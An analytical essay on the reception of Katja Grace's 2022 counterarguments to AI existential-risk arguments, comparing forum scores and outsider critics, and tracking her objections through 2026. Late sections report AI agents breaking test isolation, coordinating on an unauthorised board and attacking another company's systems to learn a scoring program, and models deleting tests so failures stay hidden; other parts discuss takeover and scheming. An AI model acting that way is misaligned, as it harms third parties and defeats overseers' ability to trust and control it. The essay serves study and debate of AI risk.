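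The annual Review gives a later judgement. These are some of the places in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, counting the winner as first:

| Place | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *AGI ruin* | Yudkowsky's reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone |
| 2 | *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* | Yudkowsky on how to act when survival looks very unlikely |
| 3 | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | Christiano's partial dissent from *AGI ruin* |
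| 4 | *Let's think about slowing down AI* | Grace's case for building AI more slowly |
| 5 | *Reward is not the optimization target* | Turner's argument that AI need not come to want reward |
| 18 | *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* | Grace's list |
| 76 | *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* | A doubt about the first step of the basic case |
| 116 | *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* | DeepMind researchers' views on Yudkowsky's claims |

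Grace's list was in the top 11 per cent of the 168 finalists and well inside the fifty posts that the site displays. Christiano and Turner both disputed common pessimistic arguments and finished in the top five, so voters were not simply ranking posts by how alarming they were. But Grace's essay on slowing down AI, which discusses what to do if the danger is real, placed higher than her list of doubts about the danger. This may be because voters were scoring importance, and a proposal to slow down AI would matter a great deal if people acted on it.

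The list's only reviewer called it one of the clearest and most comprehensive collections of counterarguments and had recommended it to people several times. The reviewer found the section on goal-directedness and Grace's outline of the basic case most useful, so some of the praise was for how clearly the list stated the argument it criticised.

Its subject, AI, also helped. AI posts held the top seven places when the Review's first stage ended. A commenter under *The LessWrong 2022 Review* complained that the readership's shift towards AI had caused this, and wanted a separate ranking for everything else. The same page announced a 50-dollar prize for a review of the DeepMind post by its author, which shows that the organisers could value a discussion that few voters ranked highly.

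The Review covers only work posted on LessWrong, which excludes most external criticism. One finalist, an insider's account of talking to more than a hundred academics about AI safety, did report outsiders' opinions, and it came 103rd.

### Scores of the insider posts

Each forum keeps a list of sceptical posts with their current scores. LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism*, Alignment Forum's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism* and EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* give these figures, with karma first and the number of comments second:

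| Insider post | LessWrong, 2 February 2026 | Alignment Forum, about December 2024 | EA Forum, 13 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's list (October 2022) | 375 / 125 | 91 / 21 | 287 / 23 |
| Sempere's doubts about AI risk (January 2023) | – | – | 442 / 116 |
| DavidW, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (February 2023) | 89 / 31 | – | 54 / 26 |
| Pope's reply to Yudkowsky (March 2023) | 363 / 233 | 79 / 72 | 166 / 21 |
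| Pope on the sharp left turn (April 2023) | 214 / 65 | 66 / 12 | 43 / 2 |
| jacob_cannell, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023) | 91 / 111 | – | – |
| titotal, *The bullseye framework* (May 2023) | 90 / 35 | – | 76 / 15 |
| Belrose and Pope on counting arguments (February 2024) | 111 / 200 | 24 / 113 | 84 / 15 |
| Turner on mistaken arguments (March 2024) | 173 / 96 | 49 / 46 | – |

In December 2025, LessWrong's *AI Risk* page showed 908 points and 701 comments for *AGI ruin*, the most successful statement in 2022 of the case Grace questioned. Grace's list had about two-fifths as many points. On the EA Forum, Sempere's essay outscored hers, although it was more about how people come to believe in AI risk than about AI.

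Comparing comments with points helps to separate an admired post from a disputed one. Grace's list had three points per comment on LessWrong, whereas Belrose and Pope's essay had almost two comments per point. On the EA Forum, the same essay had more than five points per comment. The text was identical, so the difference must come from who read it and what they wanted to discuss. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had more people who had worked on the counting argument and were ready to defend it.

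Users keep voting on old posts, so these scores don't reflect only how people first reacted. LessWrong's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism* showed Grace's list with 369 points in October 2025, and four months later the list had 375. Over the same period, Belrose and Pope's essay rose from 99 to 111, while jacob_cannell's reply to Yudkowsky fell from 109 to 91. A difference of ten or twenty points between two posts is therefore not worth explaining.

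### Chiang and the argument about corporations

The closest external match to Grace's argument about corporations is an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, which BuzzFeed published on 18 December 2017. *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022) reproduces its opening, in which Elon Musk warns American governors that AI threatens civilisation. Musk had also given the example of an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up remaking the world to grow more of them. Chiang thought this described a corporation well. In a passage that Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* quotes, he found it ironic that people hoped to give AI humane goals when society had done nothing to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He suggested that designing friendly AI was more fun to think about than regulating industry.

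Chiang and Grace used the comparison between AI and corporations in nearly opposite ways. Grace used it to look for a missing premise in the basic case. Chiang thought corporations really were out of control, and that technology billionaires had imagined an AI with their own faults. His view might explain why certain people believe the basic case, but the case could be sound even if he were right about them.

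The fullest discussion was on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong users. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the blog's author, Scott Alexander (2018), agreed that corporations and future AIs might both pursue a narrow target while ignoring everything else people value. He wrote that Facebook's staff know people enjoy meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected to treating the resemblance as evidence against the danger from AI. He compared this to arguing that, because fusion power plants would resemble stars, stars are the real power plants and engineers will never build one.

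Much of Alexander's reply was about Chiang's psychological account of Silicon Valley. As a psychiatrist, he distrusted claims that people are projecting their own faults onto something else, because anyone can invent such a claim about anything, and he made up a few about physicists as examples. He also said that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took it up later. He added that Hollywood stars campaign about global warming, but nobody thinks bad behaviour in Hollywood is a reason to doubt the climate science.

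All of this is fair as a reply to Chiang, but it gives a doubtful reader no reason to think that AI is dangerous. Alexander's commenters noticed this. The first told him that he had not answered Chiang "on the object level", meaning the question of what AI would do. Alexander replied that he would answer such an argument if Chiang ever made one, and linked to his earlier introduction to AI risk. The commenter then pointed to one in Chiang's essay, which said that superintelligence was so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spent all its time proving obscure theorems.

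Other readers responded to that argument. One said that an AI that cared only about proving theorems would want to turn people's atoms into more of its own brain. Another accepted that such an AI might be harmless but said that this would not stop a different AI from taking over. This reader compared the situation to that of an eleventh-century Chinese farmer, for whom most steppe nomads were safe neighbours until a dangerous one came along. A commenter made almost the same point to Grace in 2022 about AIs with a zealous drive to control the universe.

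The replies about corporations also resembled the later replies to Grace. Several people thought Alexander had misread an essay about capitalism as one about AI, and one argued that companies interested only in money were the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so Chiang's concern was part of the problem of AI risk. Readers of this blog engaged with the outsider's argument about as well as Grace's readers later engaged with hers, but they had to separate it from a dispute over motives that Chiang himself had started.

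### Chollet and the limits of individual intelligence

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 arguing that an intelligence explosion was impossible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary. He said there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a mind always depends on its body, surroundings and culture. He also said most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. Grace used the same idea in 2022 when she compared a Stone Age genius with an average modern American. Both also argued that people with very high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things.

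Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay within weeks in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He began by quoting a tweet in which Chollet complained that the only opposition he had met was "braindead arguments and insults". Yudkowsky judged the essay mostly on point, said it kept to arguments about the subject itself, and replied in detail.

The LessWrong thread, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, was more mixed. The person who shared the essay disagreed with its central claim but said it had taught them a lot. The first commenter quoted several sentences mockingly, said one of them was the right place to stop reading, and gave up halfway through. The original poster replied that this was premature and asked the critic to finish the essay.

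They then argued about Chollet's use of the no free lunch theorem, under which no method of searching for solutions beats any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose that each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, finding a prize in the first box does not change the odds for the second, and no strategy for choosing the next box is better than another. But if neighbouring boxes always match, opening one reveals the contents of all three. The critic correctly pointed out that the real world is full of such patterns, so the theorem does not prevent a machine from being better than people at solving real problems. This removes what the person who shared the essay had thought was one of its most important lessons.

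Another commenter went through the rest of the essay. Chollet had argued that if one human mind could design a greater intelligence, one of the billions of people who have lived would already have done so. The commenter replied that the same reasoning would prove that nobody can ever solve an unsolved problem. The commenter also thought that the gap between humans and animals was a better guide to AI than differences in IQ between humans. The same objection applies to Grace's evidence about IQ and income. The commenter accepted Chollet's point that bottlenecks, such as the difficulty of working together in large groups, slow progress, but credited it to earlier writing by Robin Hanson.

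That commenter also wrote that readers who expected an intelligence explosion should trust Chollet's forecasts less, while those impressed by his achievements should become more doubtful of an explosion. The commenter had liked one of his technical essays but suspected that this one was closer to propaganda for a general audience. The thread therefore contained careful rebuttal, mockery and speculation about the author's motives.

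Chollet's reception differed from Grace's partly because of what each of them claimed. Chollet said that an intelligence explosion was impossible, so a critic needed only to describe one way it could happen. Grace said only that she knew of no good argument for one, which a critic could refute only by providing such an argument. Her weaker claim was harder to refute, and readers could agree with part of it. In June 2024 Chollet debated AI progress in person with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who took the opposite view seriously. An appreciative EA Forum post about the episode scored 74 and received 49 comments.

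### Richards and colleagues on the case as a whole

The third comparison is with an essay in the magazine Noema in 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argued that fear of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI is already doing. They worried about surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Their doubts about extinction overlapped with the part of Grace's list about power:

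- Intelligence does not decide which species survive. In the Late Devonian period, about 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to wipe out many animals cleverer than plants.
- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to power plants and chip factories.
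- People would probably detect an attempt to kill everyone with nuclear or biological weapons, and could stop it.

The plant example resembles Grace's remark that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. It has the same weakness, since none of those species could plan as people can. The point about supplies is stronger, but Richards and his colleagues conceded that a superintelligent AI might decide it no longer needed people if the economy were fully automated. Their argument is therefore mainly about how much has to happen first. Several of the gaps Grace identified are also about delay.

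A Dartmouth undergraduate replied on LessWrong, apologising to regular readers that none of it would be new to them. The student answered each argument in turn and granted several points. The student agreed that intelligence had not decided most extinctions, but argued that humans were far enough ahead of other animals to be an exception. The student also agreed that AI depended on people for now, but said competition between countries would give them reasons to hand over more of their infrastructure. The student called it wishful thinking to suppose that people could stop an attack, because the AI would be far better at planning and deception. This last argument assumes a very large advantage in ability, which is part of what the essay and Grace's list had questioned.

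The student was harshest about the claim that extinction is a distraction, calling it the usual rhetorical strategy of people who play down the risk and comparing it to saying that long-term climate change distracts from tomorrow's heatwave. Grace's list doesn't include this claim. An EA Forum post that described "X distracts from Y" as "a thinly-disguised fight over group status / politics" scored 92 in September 2023, so many forum users evidently disliked the argument whoever made it. LessWrong also carried a calm account of a discussion with three of the essay's four authors. In the discussion, Dhanya Sridhar feared that open letters about extinction would draw money away from AI ethics. The writer of the account suggested that both sides define their terms before they argue.

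Richards is also the only one of these outsiders whose views have a forum score to compare with Grace's. In June 2022, Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed AI researchers for a podcast, posted a conversation with Richards about why he was sceptical of existential risk. It had 41 points and 12 comments on LessWrong, and 63 points and 14 comments on EA Forum. Grace's list, four months later, got about nine times as many points on LessWrong and more than four times as many on EA Forum. The interview is not among the 161 posts with a positive result in the Review.

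### Why the scores differed

These readers often encountered outside texts through rebuttals. People who read Chiang on Slate Star Codex, or the Noema essay through the student's post, read excerpts chosen by an opponent. But Trazzi's interview was not a rebuttal, and the person who linked to Chollet's essay defended it, so hostile introductions can't explain those cases.

Posts that only linked to a piece elsewhere probably scored lower for that reason. Sarah Constantin, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, wrote an essay on why she was not an "AI Doomer", and a link to it scored 61. Robin Hanson had debated Yudkowsky about AI for years, yet a link to his 2023 article on reasonable AI fears scored 41 on the EA Forum. In March 2024, less than two weeks after her essay with Pope, Belrose shared a video criticising Bostrom's argument for doom. It has 16 points on LessWrong, compared with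 111 for the essay. These people were well known on the forums, but their linked work scored about as well as Richards's interview or worse. Grace and Sempere also published their pieces elsewhere, but they put the full text on the forums, where people could read it and quote it in replies without leaving the page.

The most successful insider posts were also long. The forums estimate reading times of 34 minutes for Grace's list and 39 for Pope's reply to Yudkowsky, compared with 4 for the post about Richards. Length shows effort and gives readers more to discuss, but long posts did not always score well. A 29-minute essay of doubts about two stories of AI takeover scored 30 on LessWrong. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini posted a 26-minute argument that AI agents built from language models would reduce the risk, and it scored 39.

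Tone seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Grace was unusually tentative, writing in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that some gaps could probably be filled but "I just don't know what goes in it", which invited readers to help rather than argue. But Turner declared in his title that many arguments for AI risk were wrong, Pope disputed Yudkowsky's arguments point by point, and both posts scored well. Sempere even attributed his community's beliefs to the way it had gathered its arguments, an explanation similar to the one Chiang gave for billionaires' beliefs. However, Sempere included himself among the people who might have been misled and said he took the risk seriously.

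Insiders could also use the community's vocabulary. When Grace wrote about utility maximisers or mesa-optimisers, readers knew which step of the argument she meant and could answer it. Chiang's complaint that superintelligence could be almost anything gave them less to respond to. Outsiders can learn the vocabulary. Karnofsky had done so by 2012, and the people he criticised wrote him long, careful replies, which suggests that preparation can make up for much of a critic's lack of standing.

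Some of the difference in treatment was deserved. Grace's argument about corporations is better than Chiang's because she identifies a missing premise, while he writes largely about other people's motives. Chollet claimed more than he could prove. Richards and his colleagues come closer to Grace's quality on the question of power, but they hardly discussed how training might give an AI bad goals, a subject that takes up much of her list. A fair reader who didn't know who wrote what could still prefer her work to that of all three.

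Three comparisons are too few to distinguish between these explanations. If chance alone decided which of two critics got the warmer reception, the insider would come out ahead in all three one time in eight. The comparisons are also unequal, since only Richards has a score to compare, and the other two essays appeared almost five years before Grace's list. They do show, for example, that an editor promoted arguments he rejected, and that the founder of LessWrong wrote a serious reply to an outsider who had called his central forecast impossible. These events don't establish how the forums treat outsiders on average.

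Choosing Grace and Pope as the insiders is a further problem, since they are well known partly because their posts did well. LessWrong lists 24 sceptical posts from the start of 2022 to March 2024, mostly by people who have had far less attention. The median score of these posts is 40, and Richards's interview, with 41, ranks twelfth. Users decide which posts go on the list, so it is not a proper sample, but compared with it, Richards, the outsider, did about as well as the typical sceptic on the site, and Grace did exceptionally well.

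## What became of the objections, 2024 to 2026

The last link to Grace's list on the EA Forum dates from May 2023, seven months after she posted it, but people still raise most of her objections. Grace restated many of them in 2024, and critics of a prominent 2025 book raised similar ones. By 2026, the behaviour of existing AI systems could also count as evidence for or against some of them.

### Who linked to the list

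The EA Forum copy, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, shows 17 posts and comments that link to it, or 13 without duplicates posted to both forums. Two of the 13 date from June and July 2022, before Grace published the counterarguments, so those links were presumably added later. Six are from the last three months of 2022 and five are from 2023. Many are weekly digests, announcements and the like. Judging by the titles, only two argue about something Grace had discussed: EJT's post on coherence theorems and a short reply from October 2022 claiming that governments are more dangerous than corporations.

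Links are a poor measure of influence, because people can use an objection without citing its source. Readers who wanted a catalogue of doubts also had alternatives. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* named a different catalogue, The Crux List, as an inspiration, and sorted optimists into groups such as "Fizzlers" and "Solvabilists". Each position in the taxonomy is supposed to refute the whole case for concern, which is much more than Grace claimed for most of her gaps.

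### AI Impacts' ten arguments

Some of the reference pages that Grace had planned appeared two years after her list. In August 2024 Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, summarised ten lines of reasoning with a few counterarguments to each, and invited readers to vote on them:

1. Competent AI agents with bad goals will take control of the future. This is the basic case.
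2. AI will dominate people as people dominate other species.
3. People will leave most decisions to AI because it makes better ones, and will lose control as a result.
4. Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
5. AI will give some people the power to create futures that others would consider catastrophic.
6. AI will help people to invent and obtain other dangerous technologies.
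7. Nobody understands the mechanisms inside AI systems, so the systems are more likely to do harm.
8. AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off.
9. AI will have very large effects, which generally bring large risks.
10. Experts think there is a real chance of disaster.

These arguments overlap, as did the six that Ngo separated in 2019. AI Impacts acknowledged in a note that some of these arguments describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms.

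The new format spread Grace's gaps across replies to different arguments. Her point about Alice and Bob, that people may dominate other animals because they store knowledge in their culture, became a reply to the second argument. Her doubt about rapid progress became a reply to the fourth. In 2022 the objection about trust was that employers had reason to choose people over AIs they distrusted. In 2024 it was that people could live with AIs by keeping track of which systems were trustworthy and making them compete for users, as they do with companies. The 2024 version is less reassuring than the 2022 one if AIs can fake a good record.

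Grace, Young and Josh Hart also rewrote the basic case, trying to give it a strong form, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. Grace's 2022 version began with the claim that any given superhuman system would probably be goal-directed. The new version needed only some systems to be goal-directed, which fits her commenters' point that one zealous AI might be enough. It also loosened the definition of goal-directedness to include people, whose choices are often inconsistent. It no longer gave the fragility of human values as a reason to expect bad outcomes, and relied instead on the incentives to seek power that most goals create. It added that even if developers could give an AI good goals, society would still have to manage a population of AIs built by different groups, and the safer ones might lose out to the rest.

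These changes make the argument easier to defend, but Grace was the lead author of the revision, so they do not show that the argument's supporters had accepted her objections. Her conclusion had hardly changed. She and her co-authors called the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and thought it gave catastrophe a non-negligible probability.

The same page has seven counterarguments, which repeat about ten of the original gaps. The best new material is the example of a horse, which has aims of its own but does not pursue any of them zealously, and is probably worth more to its owner than a horse that did. It is a better example than the household robot made of reflexes, because a horse can cope with unfamiliar ground. But horses have never been in a position to take over from people, so their mildness is little evidence of what a much more capable creature would do.

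The ten arguments drew less attention than the sixteen gaps. The EA Forum copy by Grace and Young had 30 points, about a tenth of the earlier list's score. On LessWrong, one reader who was concerned about AI wrote under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that none of the ten explained very well why AI is such a risk, and told the authors to keep looking. Another thought the counterarguments were consistently bad, as though the authors had not talked to good critics. This reader suggested a better one, that AI models now understand human motives well because they learn from human writing. Grace had made a similar point about faces in 2022, so the shorter format seems to have left out one of her better-known objections.

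An AI researcher who was not a regular on LessWrong also replied to the list, in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. The researcher accepted that the risk was real but thought it distant enough that work on both capabilities and safety should continue.

### The 2025 book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares made the strong case most fully in recent years in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The "it" in the title is superintelligence built with anything like present methods. According to Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, the book also claims that people may well build such a system and that the world should take dramatic action to stop them until better methods exist.

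The book deals with some gaps better than others. The gap about speed doesn't affect its main argument, which works whether progress is fast or slow. On goal-directedness, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as though it wants things, since persistence helps it succeed. This explains where such behaviour might come from, but not how strong it has to be before it is dangerous. On values, they argue that an AI need not care about what its makers rewarded. For example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red may not care about red barns.

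They illustrate that argument with human evolution, the comparison Pope had attacked in 2023. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger well known in effective altruism, complained in a review that the book often replaced arguments with parables and mostly ignored the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning. Harms replied that the book did contain the arguments and that stories help uninformed readers, but he conceded that the main text did not fully explore those differences. The omission gives readers who already knew Pope's objection little reason to drop it, though a short book for the public can leave things out.

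Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. He got there by multiplying the chances that five possible safeguards would all fail:

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier safeguards failed | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
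| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Most of Grace's gaps concern whether AI could overpower people, which makes little difference to this estimate. If the reviewer had been certain that a superintelligent AI could win, his total would have risen only from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent. Most of his optimism came from the two steps about alignment, which together cut the risk by a factor of eleven.

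Harms objected that people who split an argument into stages tend to give each stage a moderate probability, and that with enough stages almost anything will look unlikely. The method can also exaggerate danger. Someone who gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, without thinking about any particular year, would get a 63 per cent chance of doom. Harms added that the five stages left out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse (which the reviewer had separately estimated at 8 per cent) and a gradual loss of control.

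The reviewer had said that each figure assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. It is hard to say how far those failures should change the later figures. If ordinary training fails because nobody can tell a safe AI from a deceptive one, better methods are less likely to work and near misses are harder to spot. Reducing the third figure from 70 to 40 per cent and the fourth from 60 to 30 raises the total to about 9 per cent. A commenter made a related complaint about *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, an EA Forum post by someone who had become less worried. The commenter could not see how the post's reasons added up to a fall in the chance of doom from 5 to 1 per cent.

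Harms also came close to the view of Grace, who had not seen how anyone could be nearly sure of catastrophe. He thought that a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident. He attributed the authors' own pessimism to years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. A long failed search is real evidence that a problem is hard. But outsiders cannot easily check how good the search was, and it is stronger evidence about the approaches MIRI tried than about those it considered hopeless from the start.

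Critics with no standing on the forums had trouble working out which case to answer. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examined the book together with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by another group. He took both to depend on an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, and to predict disaster within a decade. According to Harms, the claim in the book's title doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a disaster within that time.

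Some insiders had the same complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with critics of their company, Mechanize, but found "no standard argument to respond to". Barnett had written the 2023 post about GPT-4, and Erdil had discussed Grace's list with Fernandez. A commenter on the EA Forum accused the three of accepting only empirical evidence, a tactic Yudkowsky had warned about years before. Their complaint is partly fair, because when supporters drop a weak premise, critics have to answer a different argument. But dropping a weak premise also improves the argument, and critics can ask for evidence of whatever premise replaced it.

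### A verdict on each gap

The 2026 posts that revisited old arguments discussed Yudkowsky's more often than Grace's. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong user checked Yudkowsky's 2022 reasons for pessimism against what had happened since, and readers disputed the results claim by claim. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen raised a doubt about vague terms similar to Grace's, arguing that people should abandon some of the debate's concepts. He considered others, including AI alignment and recursive self-improvement, imprecise but good enough.

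The table below gives each gap one of the four fates and separates answers by argument from answers by events.

| Gap | Fate | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal-directedness | Open | AI Impacts repeated it in 2024 |
| Unmeasured forces towards goal-directedness | Answered in part, by events | Companies build agents on purpose, but nobody knows how much goal-directedness disaster requires |
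| Tolerable differences in values | Open | AI Impacts repeated it; Harms thinks nearly right is not enough |
| Small errors in training | Open | Jenner and Treutlein replied, but people still dispute how often training produces schemers |
| Value less fragile than Yudkowsky argued | Open | AI Impacts dropped fragility from the case; Harms still relies on it |
| Short-term goals | Open | Carlsmith considered long-term goals in his report on schemers; AI Impacts left this gap out |
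| Collective human success | Absorbed | Jenner and Treutlein's version does not depend on one AI slightly better than a person |
| People with tools | Open | AI Impacts repeated it |
| Trust | Open | Companies use agents they cannot fully check, but sometimes pause them |
| Headroom | Answered by argument | Jenner and Treutlein replied that AI needs room to improve in only some valuable tasks |
| Other advantages than intelligence | Open | AI Impacts still knew of no reason why intelligence should win |
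| The cost of a takeover | Open | AI Impacts mentioned it only in passing |
| Quantity of AI labour | Absorbed | Jenner and Treutlein's version is about what happens eventually |
| Speed of progress | Absorbed | The 2025 book does not depend on it |
| Vague concepts | Open | Larsen defended some terms and rejected others |
| Corporations | Answered by argument | Jenner and Treutlein replied that AI may coordinate far better |

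Ten gaps are open, three are absorbed, and three are answered at least in part. None is clearly forgotten, but Grace herself wrote the latest restatement of several open ones, so readers of the table may overestimate how much attention those gaps get. The three absorbed gaps all concern how soon AI could take over. Supporters responded with a claim that holds on any timetable, which leaves unanswered Grace's practical question of what people could do with extra time.

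### Goal-directedness after the arrival of agents

In Grace's sketch for her second gap, strongly agentic systems were only a small part of the economy. Companies have since put great effort into agents, which carry out long tasks by planning, using software and correcting their own mistakes. METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones.

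Events have therefore answered part of the second gap. Economic pressure was strong enough to produce agents without incoherent systems first having to become coherent on their own. The first gap remains more open. An agent that works for 16 hours on a program can still be like Grace's AI that behaves like someone doing a job, without trying to control anything beyond it. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in mid-2026, lists being "unagentic" among AI's remaining weaknesses, along with confusion and a poor grasp of its own situation. He still put the chance that AI would be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034 at one half.

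Commenters under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagreed about what such agents want. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about the world itself instead of its own inputs and rewards. One commenter pointed out that earlier models would sometimes delete a program's tests so that no failures showed up, and that newer ones did so less often. The commenter concluded that developers could push an AI's preferences towards real success. Another answered that nobody knew what the models' preferences were or had a reliable way to choose them. The improvement is good news about one kind of cheating, but it would look the same if models had learned to cheat only where nobody checks, so it does little to settle how large Grace's *d* is.

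### Many AIs acting together

Grace had guessed that AIs would coordinate better than people, while the commenter who compared AIs to soldiers thought that secret coordination would be hard. An incident in July 2026 bears on both views. According to METR's brief independent investigation, published that August, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

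Applying the incident to Grace's gaps is this report's own reading, not METR's or a forum post's. The incident weakens the hope that coordination problems will keep AIs in check, and gives some support to Jenner and Treutlein's answer about corporations. It also shows a limit to the gap about short-term goals. Wanting to do well in one test is a very short-term goal, but it was enough to make hundreds of agents break into systems they had no permission to enter.

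Other details support Grace's view. The agents sought information about a score and did not try to seize lasting power, much as she would expect if a takeover is rarely the best way to reach a goal. About 500 of them did not take part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, so people noticed and could respond. OpenAI's technical report is less reassuring on this point, because the company took another four days to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

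The aftermath is also a small test of the reviewer's estimate that people would probably shut down dangerous AI after a near miss. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September after other agents had probed American government websites. Warnings did lead to restraint, but it was one company's temporary decision about its own systems, whereas the reviewer was imagining a worldwide ban after a much more frightening incident.

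A ban would need public support. *Have we already lost?*, an assessment from early 2026, counted Americans' distrust of AI as a reason for optimism, though the distrust had more to do with jobs and electricity than with extinction. Grace had expected distrust to work mainly through employers. It may have more effect through politics, because voters can restrain a company that is willing to take the risk.

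Grace's readers had begun to discuss how people restrain powerful organisations two years earlier. One commenter under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* argued that corporations could threaten human survival if nobody kept them in check, and gave examples of companies that had caused great harm for profit. When someone asked whether the same checks would work on AI, the commenter hoped so but warned that governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford teams of accountants to find loopholes. An organisation with advanced AI could put far more intelligence into the search. This is a better reply to Grace's comparison than saying that corporations are dangerous too, because it identifies which safeguard might fail and why.

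### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The case for rapid progress depends heavily on AI doing AI research. Grace had pointed out that a feedback loop can be slow, and the evidence from 2026 is still hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but those figures relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In July, for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

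AI could do a large share of research work and still have little effect on the overall pace. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent, 100 times. This is Amdahl's law, which a commenter under *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* had used to argue that adding more computer chips brings diminishing returns. Applied to research, the law can support either side, because it explains why heavy use of AI has not yet produced an explosion but also means that research could speed up dramatically as the last human tasks disappear.

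Forum writers did discuss this evidence, though in connection with Yudkowsky's predictions. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* noted that the sudden jump in ability Yudkowsky had expected had not happened, even though AI companies were already using AI heavily in their research. A commenter replied that this was no surprise, because people still had to supervise the work and the models could not judge their own progress for long. Another reported that Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now gave it only a 40 per cent chance. He defined a gradual takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one.

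People further from the community also had doubts about speed. In January 2026 a commenter under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* argued that most of the ideas behind modern AI are old, and that the only major innovation of the past decade was the Transformer, the 2017 network design that language models use. That is a reason to doubt that a revolutionary new design is imminent, but it matters less if larger versions of the existing design keep improving, as they have since GPT-4. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more fully that progress has strict speed limits and that AI will spread slowly through the economy. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes six of their claims, and members of the project also debated both men in person or online.

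Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI were already making research much faster, the score should probably have started to rise more quickly, unless the remaining problems were also getting harder. In Grace's sketch of slow progress, AI contributes to AI research, as other technologies do, without producing a superintelligence in minutes. Late 2026 fits that description, but so would the early stages of a much faster takeoff.
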